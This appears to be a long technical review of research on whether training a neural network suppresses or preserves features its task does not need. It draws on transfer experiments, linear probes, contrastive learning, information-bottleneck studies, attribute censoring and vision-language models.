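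### Bob's accuracy when the tasks are unrelated

At β = 0, Bob scored higher than the 10% he would get if Alice's image networks discarded the right half as thoroughly as the two-input model discards *x*₂. Mohamud and Brink attribute this to Alice's random starting weights, because some of what those weights encode about the right half survives her training.

At low values of β, Bob also did better with Alice's convolutional network than with her fully connected one, although the convolutional network's maps show that it made almost no use of the right half. One would expect both results if the network's shared filters still detected strokes in both halves while its output depended only on the left. The layers that Bob inherits would then still contain information about the right digit, even though Alice's network made little use of it.

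The fully connected network produced a different map, which showed a response to the right half of a sample MNIST-MNIST image at both β = 0 and β = 1. So the main result, that Alice's network learns to ignore the unrelated digit, holds for one of the two architectures.

To test whether the random starting weights were responsible, Mohamud and Brink retrained Alice's fully connected network as if an oracle had told her which pixels were irrelevant to her. All the first-layer weights for the right half of the image started at zero. The table gives the accuracies at β = 0 in per cent. Its last column gives Alice's score on the mirrored dataset, with random starting weights, as an estimate of what Bob could reach by training a fully connected network from scratch.

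| Dataset | Alice, random start | Alice, zero start | Bob, after Alice's zero start | Estimate for Bob from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 97.76 | 98.13 | about 49 | 97.76 |
| MNIST-SVHN | 97.85 | 97.99 | about 20 | 77.74 |
| SVHN-MNIST | 77.74 | 79.43 | about 69 | 97.85 |
| SVHN-SVHN | 78.89 | 79.99 | about 19 | 78.89 |

The zero start improved Alice's accuracy on all four datasets. At β = 1, when the right half is useful to her, the same change made little difference, raising her accuracy on two datasets and lowering it on the other two, by at most 0.21 points. This suggests that at β = 0 her ordinary fully connected network uses the right half, and that this lowers her accuracy somewhat.

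After the zero start, the map at β = 0 showed Alice's network ignoring most of the right half. Bob still scored well above 10%, about as well as he had with the network that started from random weights, even though the two maps were visibly different.

Mohamud and Brink explain that stochastic gradient descent, the usual batch-by-batch training, moves the weights slightly away from zero. In any one batch, some right-hand pixels happen to match some left-hand labels, and the update reflects these coincidences. Bob scored 69% when a handwritten digit was next to a house number and 49% when it was next to another handwritten digit. One possible reason is that Alice makes more mistakes on house numbers, so the updates to Alice stay larger and change the right-hand weights more.

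Slight disturbances can be enough because Bob can amplify them. Suppose the two hidden units from the introduction were *h*₁ = *a* + 0.01*s* and *h*₂ = *a* − 0.01*s*, where *a* is what Alice needs and *s* is what Bob needs. Alice's output, *h*₁ + *h*₂, is 2*a*, so *s* would get an attribution of zero. Bob computes 50*h*₁ − 50*h*₂ and gets *s* back exactly. (He needs large weights to do it, so noise in the activations or a penalty on his weights would make it harder.)

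Some of the paper's conclusions are therefore too strong. Mohamud and Brink write that Bob can partly recover features "completely wiped by Alice". If he retrains only the output layer, she cannot have wiped them completely, because he has no other source of information about the right digit. If he retrains earlier layers, he may be relearning the features from his own images.

Bob's scores do not measure how much Alice's training weakened the right digit, either. They fall far short of the estimates for a network trained from scratch, but that gap includes the accuracy lost by freezing layers that were never trained on the right digit. Isolating the effect of her training would also require his accuracy with her untrained network.

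### Limits of the left-right comparison

The black baseline makes it hard to compare a handwritten digit with a photograph, because a brighter half can get higher scores even if the network treats the two halves alike. Suppose a linear network gave every pixel the same weight, and the average brightness was 0.5 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The average score on the left would then be five times that on the right.

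On SVHN-MNIST and MNIST-SVHN, a gap between the two halves could therefore be partly due to brightness. MNIST-MNIST and SVHN-SVHN avoid this problem because both halves come from the same dataset. Comparing the right half at β = 0 with the right half at β = 1 also avoids it, because the kind of image there stays the same. The finding that Alice's convolutional network responds more to the right half when the labels agree does not depend on brightness.

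Another difficulty is that Mohamud and Brink describe averaging the integrated gradient values on each side but do not mention taking absolute values first. If the values kept their signs, they could cancel. For example, the upper curve of a 3 on the right might raise Alice's score for one answer while the lower curve lowers it. Strong values of opposite sign should be visible pixel by pixel in the sample maps, but a few samples cannot rule out cancellation across 1,000 images.

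The map also depends on which output it is computed for. Alice's network produces ten scores, one for each digit. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to an object-recognition network, they computed the gradients only for the highest-scoring class. A map computed this way for Alice's network would miss the right-hand digit if it affected only the other nine scores, even though that effect could change the network's answer by raising one of them above the highest.

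All of these problems concern a single trained network, and training from a different random start could produce a different map. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the pixel gradients of image classifiers vary considerably with the randomness of training, including the starting weights. They also tested several attribution methods, including integrated gradients. The amount of noise differed between methods, but retraining could produce qualitatively different attributions with all of them. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the influence of any single image, but the result still depends on how that one network was trained.

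The accuracies in the zero-start test are single numbers, with no spread across training runs, which matters most for the small differences. Alice's gain of 0.37 points on MNIST-MNIST would be 37 images in a test set of 10,000, and another random start could plausibly reverse it. Alice's gain of 1.69 points on SVHN-MNIST is harder to dismiss, especially since all four differences at β = 0 are in the same direction. Bob's scores of 49% and 69% are so far above 10% that variation between runs is unlikely to explain them.

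### Retraining more layers

Mohamud and Brink also let Bob retrain more than the output layer. The more layers he retrained, the better he did, and the improvement was largest when the two tasks had little in common. At high β, the deeper layers of Alice's network already computed much of what he needed, so he gained less by retraining them.

They advise Bob to reuse only the lower layers when the tasks are nearly unrelated. They also hypothesise that the number of layers Bob should retrain for the best results could indicate how closely his task is correlated with Alice's. This would help someone who has downloaded a network and knows little about its training data. But the best number probably also depends on how many labelled images Bob has and how hard his digits are to read, so he would have to account for both before using it to measure correlation.

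### Dogs, cats, camels and beds

The last experiment uses photographs again. Alice trains ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, on 20,000 pictures of cats and dogs for 200 epochs. The network reaches about 94% accuracy on 5,000 test pictures. Bob has four tasks that Mohamud and Brink took from Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task has two equally common classes.

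| Bob's task | Training images | Test images | Presumed correlation with cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel or bed | 1,348 | 338 | High |
| Coffee or coin | 2,296 | 574 | Low |
| Cattle or bed | 3,680 | 920 | High |
| Coffee or bread | 3,680 | 920 | Low |

The correlations are a guess based on common sense. Camels and dogs are mostly outdoors, and beds and cats are mostly indoors. Coffee and coins have no such link.

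Bob first used Alice's network unchanged, treating her two answers as his two classes. Mohamud and Brink report remarkably high accuracy on the two tasks with beds, and accuracy slightly below chance on the two with coffee. The shortfall is probably noise, since the standard error of a 50% score on 574 test images is about 2 percentage points. Retraining the output layer improved accuracy on all four tasks, and most on the coffee tasks.

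The gain on the coffee tasks resembles Bob's above-chance accuracy at β = 0. Alice's output did not help distinguish coffee from coins, but her last hidden layer held enough information for Bob to do better. This gain is weaker evidence than the digit results, because the experiment did not control for what cat and dog photographs have in common with pictures of coffee. Both Alice and Bob could use general-purpose detectors of edges, colours and textures, so Bob may be reusing features that Alice's task needed.

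Mohamud and Brink also suggest that Bob gains more from fine-tuning when he has more images. They compare the first two tasks with the last two, but these differ in their classes as well as their numbers of images, with cattle replacing camels and bread replacing coins. Comparing the cattle-or-bed task with the coffee-or-bread task is better controlled, because both have 3,680 training images.

Even for the tasks with beds, it is unclear which feature Bob inherited. Alice's network may have learned to recognise outdoor settings, as the guess about correlation assumes. It may equally have classified camels and cattle as dogs because they have long legs and muzzles, and beds as cats because cats often lie on soft furnishings. Accuracy on these four tasks cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but testing on photographs of camels indoors and beds outdoors could.

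## The view that training suppresses features the task does not need

The two-digit experiment did not measure how well Bob could have read the right digit from Alice's network before she trained it. Hermann and Lampinen had made this kind of measurement on other images in 2020, and their results are the strongest evidence that training suppresses features a task does not need. They used probes, which read the activations directly, so they avoided the problems with baselines, black pixels and cancelled scores that complicate attribution maps.

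### Reading features before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen made two sets of pictures in which they controlled the features. Each Trifeature picture shows one object, which has one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They drew each combination 100 times, varying the object's rotation and position, which gave 100,000 pictures. Each Navon picture shows a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

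They trained two image networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, to name one feature while the others varied independently. Colour, for example, could not help a network that had to name the shape. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe for each feature on its upper layers, and did the same with an untrained network. Each Trifeature network handled seven values of each feature, so guessing gives 14.3% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for the Navon pictures, which had 23 letters.

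In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture, and all three could be read well above chance. On the Navon pictures, a probe of AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for ResNet-50.

Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but accuracy stayed above chance. This was true for both architectures and both image sets. In AlexNet, the other features were easiest to decode in the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in the layers after it.

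Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole patterns of activation and found that two networks trained on different Trifeature tasks resembled each other less than either resembled an untrained network. This suggests that training on different tasks moves networks away from their random initialization in different directions, while preserving much of it.

Some details of the design may have exaggerated the suppression. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed AlexNet's last layers in proportion to the number of classes, which left only 29 units per layer for Trifeature and little room for irrelevant features. They left the effect of width as an open question. Narrow layers cannot be the whole explanation, because the irrelevant features also faded in ResNet-50, whose convolutional layers were not narrowed. Hermann and Lampinen also kept the version of each network that did best on validation pictures,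 which contained values of the irrelevant features that were absent from the training data. For instance, they validated a colour network on shapes it had not been trained on. That choice probably favoured networks whose activations varied less with shape.

If a linear probe's accuracy falls, training may have weakened the feature, or it may have moved the feature into a form that no weighted sum can read. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, compared trained linear probes with fixed random projections of the activations, which are not fitted to the feature. They found that what a trained probe can recover and what a fixed projection exposes may change differently during training. A feature can therefore be called weaker only with respect to a particular method of reading it.

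Later comparisons with untrained networks have not always found a drop. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to propose molecules, testing for several chemical properties across 32,054 molecules. The probe's score for drug-likeness was 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the untrained copy scored no more than 0.036 below the trained network on any property. Yet only the trained network could propose high-scoring molecules that chemists can make. The paper concludes that these probes could not detect what training had achieved. Similar probe scores would therefore also be poor evidence that training had left the network's features unchanged.

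*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) found that training can strengthen features that are not part of the loss. The researchers trained a network to model a game and, in some runs, added to the loss the error of a linear probe for a few features, such as the player's vertical position and speed. Only in those runs did other features of the game also become easier to read than in an untrained network. The features of a game depend on one another, so learning one may require learning others. Hermann and Lampinen, by contrast, deliberately made their features independent.

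### When two features predict the label

A feature can be relevant to a task without being needed for it. Hermann and Lampinen created this situation by correlating two features. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could classify the shapes perfectly from colour alone.

Training did not strengthen both features equally. When shape and colour were correlated, colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, while shape was harder to read in two of the upper layers than before training. When shape and texture were correlated, shape was easier to read than texture, which fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, too, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same before training, so probing an untrained network can partly predict which feature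 will be harder to read after training.

In the researchers' next experiment, one feature still determined the label, while a second matched it with a probability that ranged from 0.1, which they treated as unrelated, to 0.9. The second feature stayed suppressed by roughly the same amount until the probability reached 0.9, where its readability rose slightly above the untrained level. The researchers had expected it to become more readable as the probability increased. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a β of a little under 0.9 in the two-digit experiment. The least-squares model of that experiment similarly gives the second input little weight until the correlation is high.

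Bob's accuracy, by contrast, rose steadily with β. The two findings are compatible because Hermann and Lampinen trained and tested their probes on pictures in which the features were independent, so a probe could not use colour to predict shape. The features were still correlated in Bob's images, so Bob could repeat Alice's answer.

### Features that training never built

Hermann and Lampinen replaced the pictures with lists of 32 zeros and ones to study a feature that, unlike colour or shape, is missing from an untrained network. The first 16 numbers contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 contained a hard feature, which depended on whether two particular numbers were different. No weighted sum can compute the hard feature, because neither number alone gives any information about it.

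The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100% and trained a small five-layer network on 256 examples. To find out which feature the network relied on, they tested it on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label.

The network began to rely more on the easy feature than on the hard one before the easy feature was the more accurate of the two. It already did so when the easy feature was right 80% of the time. If the two features err independently, this lowers accuracy, because the best policy is to follow the hard feature whenever they disagree. That policy gives 90% accuracy, whereas following the easy feature gives 80%.

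A probe of the last hidden layer could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples did little better. But a linear probe could still read the individual input numbers with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature made from them did not predict the label. So the network had kept much of the information needed for the hard feature without combining it. Reading the two relevant numbers separately and comparing them would give the right answer when both readings were right or both were wrong, which is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68% of the time, if the errors are independent. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

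Before training, a probe could decode the hard feature only at chance, so training could not have made it less decodable. This report defines suppression as a decrease caused by training. Hermann and Lampinen call the hard feature suppressed, but under this definition it is more accurately described as a feature the network never learned to represent.

The same experiment contains a real case of suppression. In runs where the easy feature predicted the correct answer only 65% of the time, a probe could decode that feature with about 75% accuracy before training. The probe's accuracy rose sharply early in training, then fell as the network learned the hard feature, but remained above chance.

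Bob may be able to amplify a suppressed feature by retraining only the output layer, as he did with traces of the right digit. If Alice's network never built the feature, he has to compute it from whatever inputs remain in the frozen layers. For a feature like the hard one, that takes at least one new nonlinear layer.

### Competing features in contrastive learning

The literature on contrastive learning also uses the term "feature suppression", mostly for useful features that a network fails to learn. Contrastive learning needs no labels. The software makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains the network to give the two copies similar outputs and other photographs different ones. For one pair of copies, a common form of the loss, called InfoNCE, is

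loss = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

Here *s*⁺ is the similarity between the outputs for the two copies, and each *s*ᵢ⁻ is the similarity between one of those outputs and the output for another photograph. The temperature τ controls how much the loss concentrates on the photographs that are hardest to tell apart. Anything that both copies share, such as colour, an object or a stray mark, can help lower the loss.

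Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested what happens when such features compete. In one experiment, they placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other. They trained networks on these images with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and then used linear probes to identify digits of each size. The table gives some of the probes' accuracies, in per cent, at a temperature of 0.2.

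| Width of the other digit, in pixels | Small digit, contrastive | Other digit, contrastive | Small digit, trained with labels | Small digit, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 24.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 20.3 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 16.5 |

Contrastive training learned almost nothing about the small digit when its neighbour was large, although a network trained with labels learned it easily. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 helped, but accuracy on the small digit still fell to 39.9% next to the largest neighbour. Even the lowest score, 20.3%, was slightly above an untrained network's 16.5%. Contrastive training therefore failed to build a feature that it would have built next to a smaller digit, rather than weakening one that was already there.

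Chen and colleagues found that a few bits of easily learned information can have the same effect. They added channels of random bits to each image, using the same bits for both copies. This quickly ruined what the network learned about the image itself, both with handwritten digits and with larger photograph datasets. This is probably because the loss only requires the network to distinguish the images it processes together. Ten bits allow 1,024 codes, as many as there are images in a large batch, so the network can greatly lower the loss without learning anything about the picture. The same bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which has to rebuild the whole image.

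*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports a similar failure with SimCLR. The researchers put a different watermark in the corner of each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The loss dropped quickly to zero, which left little training signal for learning what the pictures showed. Without the watermarks, the loss fell much more slowly.

Better optimisation would not necessarily prevent suppression. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define a feature as suppressed if the network's outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. They prove that, with unlimited comparison photographs and evenly distributed features, some networks that suppress a given feature and some that preserve it both reach the lowest possible loss. In that limit, the loss is lowest when two copies of a photograph get the same output and the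 outputs for all photographs spread evenly over a sphere. A network can achieve this by outputting only the colour or only the shape.

In practice, a network can reach a lower loss while representing harder features worse. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 contrastive networks on Trifeature with different settings. Those with lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Lowering the temperature improved shape and texture but harmed colour. The researchers also adjusted the similarities in the loss so that the features already in use separated the photographs less easily. This made all three features easier to read at all three temperatures tested.

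Another of their theorems applies to features that a task does not need. Suppose the network only has to distinguish red photographs from other red ones, and blue photographs from other blue ones, so colour is useless. To reach the lowest loss in the same idealised limit, the network must spread its outputs for red photographs evenly over the whole sphere, and do the same for blue photographs. The outputs then have the same distribution for every colour, so the network has suppressed colour completely.

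Like Alice's loss, however, this theorem concerns only the final output, so colour could survive in an earlier layer. Chen and colleagues note that the earlier layer gives a much better representation than the output, and users commonly reuse that layer and discard the rest.

Recent work on contrastive learning still does not distinguish features that training suppressed from features the network never learned. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) counts a target feature as suppressed if the network's representation does not fully capture it. This definition is sensible for someone who needs the target features, but it involves no comparison with an untrained network, so it cannot show whether training removed anything.

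### The claim that networks compress their input

The strongest version of the suppression view holds that all deep networks, as they learn, discard information about the input that does not help predict the label. It comes from the *information bottleneck*, a theory of how to summarise data. The theory uses mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. For an input *X*, a label *Y* and a layer's activations *T*, the ideal *T* has as much information about *Y* as possible for a given amount of information about *X*.

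Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that ordinary training approaches this ideal by itself. They trained small networks on inputs of 12 binary numbers, which have 4,096 possible patterns. Rotating a pattern on a sphere did not change its label, so the patterns fell into 64 groups, and a network needed only the group to predict the label. Specifying the group takes at most 6 bits, compared with 12 for the full pattern.

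Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used networks of tanh units, whose activations always lie between −1 and 1. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's activation fell into. Across 50 random starts, the layers gained information about the label in a first phase lasting a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. The researchers attributed this loss, which they called compression, to the randomness of batch-by-batch training, which keeps changing the weights after the errors have become small. They described compression as a general property of such training but said it should be verified on larger problems.

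Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with tanh units but found no compression phase with ReLU units, which most practical networks use. They traced the difference to the binning of activations. As training increases the weights, tanh activations crowd towards −1 and 1. If a single unit receives a standard normal input with a weight of 10, about 87% of its activations land in the top or bottom bin, so the bin indicates little more than whether the input was positive. The unit still loses no information, because each input produces a different activation. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so they keep spreading over more bins as the weights grow.

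Saxe and colleagues also found that compression did not depend on randomness in the training updates, the proposed cause. When they removed that randomness by computing each update from the whole training set, tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Compression was not reliably linked to good performance on new data either, since some networks compressed and still overfitted, while others did well without compressing.

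Yet the same paper supports a narrower form of the suppression view. Saxe and colleagues gave a deep linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the answer and 70 were noise. The layer's total information about the input did not fall during training. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning to use the other 30. An overall measure of compression would not have shown this suppression. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that compression can also occur in ReLU networks if the task contains both relevant and irrelevant information.

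A feature can remain recoverable even when this kind of information about it falls. Saxe and colleagues' network contained no noise, so to get a finite value they had to calculate the information as if the activations were noisy. For one unit that multiplies an irrelevant input by a weight *w*, with the input and the noise both normal and of variance 1, the information is ½ log₂(1 + *w*²) bits. If training shrinks *w* from 1 to 0.1, the information falls from 0.5 bits to 0.007. But without the added noise, multiplying the activation by ten recovers the input exactly.

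The choice of estimator still affects the results. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) found that two ways of estimating information led to different interpretations of the same kind of image network. One of them, which replaces the bins with a smooth density estimate, showed no interpretable pattern. But both methods showed a long, gradual compression when the language model BERT was adapted to a new task. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many earlier studies are unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists. It therefore examines networks whose activations take only two values, in layers small enough to estimate the information reliably, and concludes that more compression does not necessarily mean better performance on new data.

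One can also test for suppression without estimating information. Samanta and colleagues trained the other outputs of their small autoencoders either with the unwanted feature present in the inputs or with it set to zero. A linear probe's AUROC for the feature was 0.194 lower when the feature had been present, even though the network still carried nonlinear information about it.

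## The view that unneeded features stay in the network unused

Even in the experiments that best support suppression, the unneeded feature rarely disappears. Hermann and Lampinen could still decode it with above-chance accuracy, and Bob did better than chance even when his digit was unrelated to Alice's. Other researchers regard this remaining information as the main finding. They hold that a trained network carries a lot of information its task doesn't require, so a feature that is ignored in the output can still be present in the activations.

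People who hold this view have good reason to expect unneeded features to stay in the network. Alice's loss depends only on her network's answer, and the edge and texture detectors the network needs to recognize dogs also respond to lawns.

### Reading race and identity from a gender classifier

Song and Shmatikov call it *overlearning* when a network trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise things outside that objective. They trained networks on seven datasets, then trained an "attack model", a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers, to predict a second attribute from each network's last hidden layer. The table gives the attack model's accuracy in per cent, where guessing means always choosing the most common answer. The last two columns give its accuracy after two attempts to remove the attribute during training.

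| Network trained to predict | Attribute read | Guessing | Ordinary training | Adversarial censoring | Information-theoretic censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.52 | 62.18 | 53.28 | 53.30 |
| Gender, from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.42 | 33.65 | 30.23 | 10.61 |
| Indoors or outdoors | Kind of scene | 1.37 | 31.03 | 12.56 | 2.29 |
| Mortality index, from medical records | Age range | 16.00 | 32.52 | 32.00 | 26.60 |
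| Age of a Twitter user | Author | 6.93 | 38.46 | 34.27 | – |
| Score of a Yelp review | Author | 15.88 | 33.09 | 27.32 | – |
| Identity, from a face | Whether two faces share a photo | 68.50 | 87.95 | 69.96 | 82.02 |

With ordinary training, the attack model was more accurate than guessing on every dataset. Song and Shmatikov describe the attributes as neither finer versions of the labels nor correlated with them, but this is doubtful for some rows. Each of the 500 people has one gender, so identity determines the gender label, and a network could learn gender partly by learning faces. Still, knowing the gender can at most double the accuracy of a guess, to 2.84%, so 33.65% is striking. Likewise, a kitchen is always indoors, so recognizing one is enough to label the scene. Race is a cleaner test because it carries almost no information about gender.

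Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. The attack model predicted race correctly 60.81% to 61.99% of the time, almost as often as when the training faces were of mixed races. They take this to mean that networks overlearn even attributes missing from their training data. But "learn" seems the wrong word, since training on one race can hardly teach a network the differences between races. More likely, its layers pass on skin tone and other general properties of the image, as the layers of an untrained network might.

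### Attempts to censor the attribute

In adversarial censoring, a second network tries to read the attribute while the first one trains. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

E[γ log *p*(*s* | *z*) − log *p*(*y* | *z*)]

Here *z* stands for the activations, *s* for the attribute and *y* for the label. The adversary raises the first term by predicting *s* well. The main network lowers the whole expression by making *y* easy and *s* hard to predict from *z*, and γ sets the weight of the second objective. Information-theoretic censoring instead makes the activations noisy and penalises the information they carry about the input and about the attribute.

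Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress what a network has overlearned. Most rows of the table support this conclusion. In the last row, information-theoretic censoring cut the network's accuracy at its own task from 77.34% to 29.64%, but the attack model was still 82.02% accurate. The scene classifier is an exception. The same method reduced the attack model's accuracy to 2.29%, no better than one could do knowing only whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and lowered the classifier's accuracy at its own task by only 1.59 points.

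Activations can also retain information about a censored attribute when an attack infers it with low accuracy. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network to recognise the attribute, learned a transformation from the censored activations to that network's activations, and ran the attack on the transformed activations. After adversarial censoring, this raised the accuracy for race from 53.28% to 59.38%, close to the uncensored 62.18%. No transformation can restore information that the activations do not carry, so the adversarial training had made some of the information about race harder to recover without removing it.

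Song and Shmatikov suspect that overlearning is unavoidable for some tasks, because a network may need general low-level features that also serve other tasks. When they censored the first layer of a gender classifier at full strength, its accuracy on gender fell by 45.25 points. At half strength, it fell by only 1.66 points, so the larger drop may reflect a badly balanced training run rather than a hard limit.

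### Adding suppression by design

Panwar, Tater and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of overlapping attributes in *Reducing Overlearning through Disentangled Representations by Suppressing Unknown Tasks*. They drew 63,000 training pictures of simple objects in which every combination of shape, colour, size, location and background appeared equally often, so the other features carried no information about the shape. They trained Inception-v1, a 22-layer image network, to name the shape, which it did with 99.98% accuracy. They then fitted small nonlinear networks to the activations of a late layer.

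| Feature read from the shape network | Guessing | Accuracy | After suppression with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 25.0 | 99.98 | – |
| Size | 33.3 | 97.29 | – |
| Background colour | 33.3 | 92.05 | 33.37 |
| Object colour | 14.3 | 51.25 | 17.94 |

To suppress object colour, Panwar and colleagues attached a second output that learned to predict it. They reversed that output's gradient before it reached the shared layers, so that each update changed those layers to make colour harder to predict. This lowered the accuracy for object colour from 51.25% to 26.83%. They then replaced the true colour labels with new random ones for every batch, hoping to suppress any classification with the same number of classes. Accuracy fell further (last column).

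It is unclear why random labels should work better than true ones, since they have no connection to colour. Unlike Song and Shmatikov, Panwar and colleagues also did not try to undo the disguise, so a score near guessing is weak evidence that the colour was gone. Ordinary training provides stronger evidence, because it left the background readable at 92.05% in Inception-v1. If it removed features that a task does not need, nobody would have to add a second output to remove them. This rules out complete suppression, but ordinary training may still have partly suppressed the background.

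Location is the extreme case in these pictures, and convolutional networks can retain information about it even though their filters are the same everywhere in the image. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) reports a "surprising degree" of information about absolute position in commonly used networks of this kind. Such features also do not always fade towards the output. In one network trained to name objects, an object's position, size and pose could be read more accurately from the last hidden layer than from any earlier one. Training a network to name objects can apparently make some of these properties easier to read, even though the name does not depend on them.

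### Visual information that language models leave unused

Recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Such a model usually has an image encoder that turns the picture into activations, a projector that converts the activations into input for a language model, and the language model, which writes the answer. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that can be obtained from the encoder's activations alone with the answers the whole model gives.

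Fu and colleagues connected each of four encoders to the same language model, Vicuña v1.5. They kept the encoders' weights fixed, so any gap in accuracy between an encoder and the whole model had to arise after the encoder. In three of the six tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second picture has four, and the model must pick the one that matches. To get an answer from the encoder alone, they compared its activations at the first point with those at the other four and chose the most similar. For another task, judging which of two objects is nearer, they trained an extra output to estimate depth. They also gave the whole model a blank picture to see how it would answer without visual information. The table gives percentage accuracies for DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabelled pictures.

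| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Choose the nearer object | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Choose the closer art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

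On four of these six tasks, the model did little or no better with the picture than without it. Fu and colleagues then looked for the point where the information was lost. Their readouts kept working through the projector and most of the language model, although those for art style and function got much worse in the last layer. Training a better prompt barely helped. Fine-tuning the language model on 5,000 examples of a task usually helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector, with the same number of adjustable weights in each. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model fails to use information that is easy to read from its layers.

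The comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because the researchers read its activations at the marked points, whereas the whole model first had to find the points and their letters. A bigger problem with applying the result to Alice is that these features are needed to answer the question. The encoder was also frozen, so later training could not have weakened its features. The study is good evidence that a network can contain information without using it, but it has little bearing on whether training preserves features that a task does not need.

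Shkolnikov (2026) found the same kind of gap in estimates of finger joint angles. A linear probe of Qwen2.5-VL-3B was off by 7.28° on average, while the best of the model's written answers were off by 20.0°. Judging by the spread of the angles, always answering with the average would be off by only about 10°. After light fine-tuning on 2,000 pictures, the written answers were off by 7.45°, almost matching the probe.

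Two other papers compare models' wrong answers with their internal activity. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the deeper layers of these models often attend to the relevant part of the picture even when the answer is wrong. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) offers more direct evidence, since attention shows only where a model draws information from. Its probes recovered the true number of objects from models that then gave the wrong number. Strengthening the direction the probes identified improved one model's counting, which suggests that the model could have used the information. All of this work used synthetic pictures and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current systems.

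Unused information does not necessarily stay intact. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that the activations for different parts of a picture grow more alike in deeper layers, which may explain why these models' answers depend less on fine visual detail than their accuracy suggests. In Shkolnikov's experiments, the language model did not use finger angles, which also became steadily harder to read in its later layers. Fine-tuning the model to report the angles preserved the signal there.

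### Presence and preservation

Above-chance decoding shows that a feature is present in a trained network, but to tell whether training preserved it, we also need to know how well it could be decoded before training. Neither Song and Shmatikov nor Panwar and colleagues report the same decoding test on an untrained copy of their networks.

Panwar and colleagues read object colour with 51.25% accuracy, where guessing gives 14.3%, but the comparison with an untrained Inception-v1 is missing. If the untrained network gave 90%, training would have removed about half of colour's advantage over guessing, whereas if it gave 30%, training would have made colour easier to read. The first seems more likely, since Hermann and Lampinen read colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet, though they used a different network and different pictures. The 99.98% accuracy for location may not depend on training.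 If the layer keeps separate units for separate parts of the picture, as such layers often do, the object's location can be read from which units respond, whatever the weights.

The claim that these features go *unused* needs separate evidence. Neither study tested whether changing the attribute changed the output. The gender classifier may well have used identity, since it would have helped, and a shape classifier that is right 99.98% of the time could still have scores that shift slightly with the background. The experiments on vision-language models provide stronger evidence because they compare the models' answers with what their activations contain.

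Training can weaken a feature and still leave it readable, so this view and the suppression view conflict only in their extreme versions. Hermann and Lampinen's results show that training does not simply leave unneeded features unchanged, but it does not always erase them either, since background colours are still readable in Panwar and colleagues' shape network. The remaining dispute is over how much each feature is weakened, and in which layer. Running the same probes on an untrained Inception-v1 would answer that for one network, using existing pictures.

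## The view that attribution maps cannot show what a network ignores

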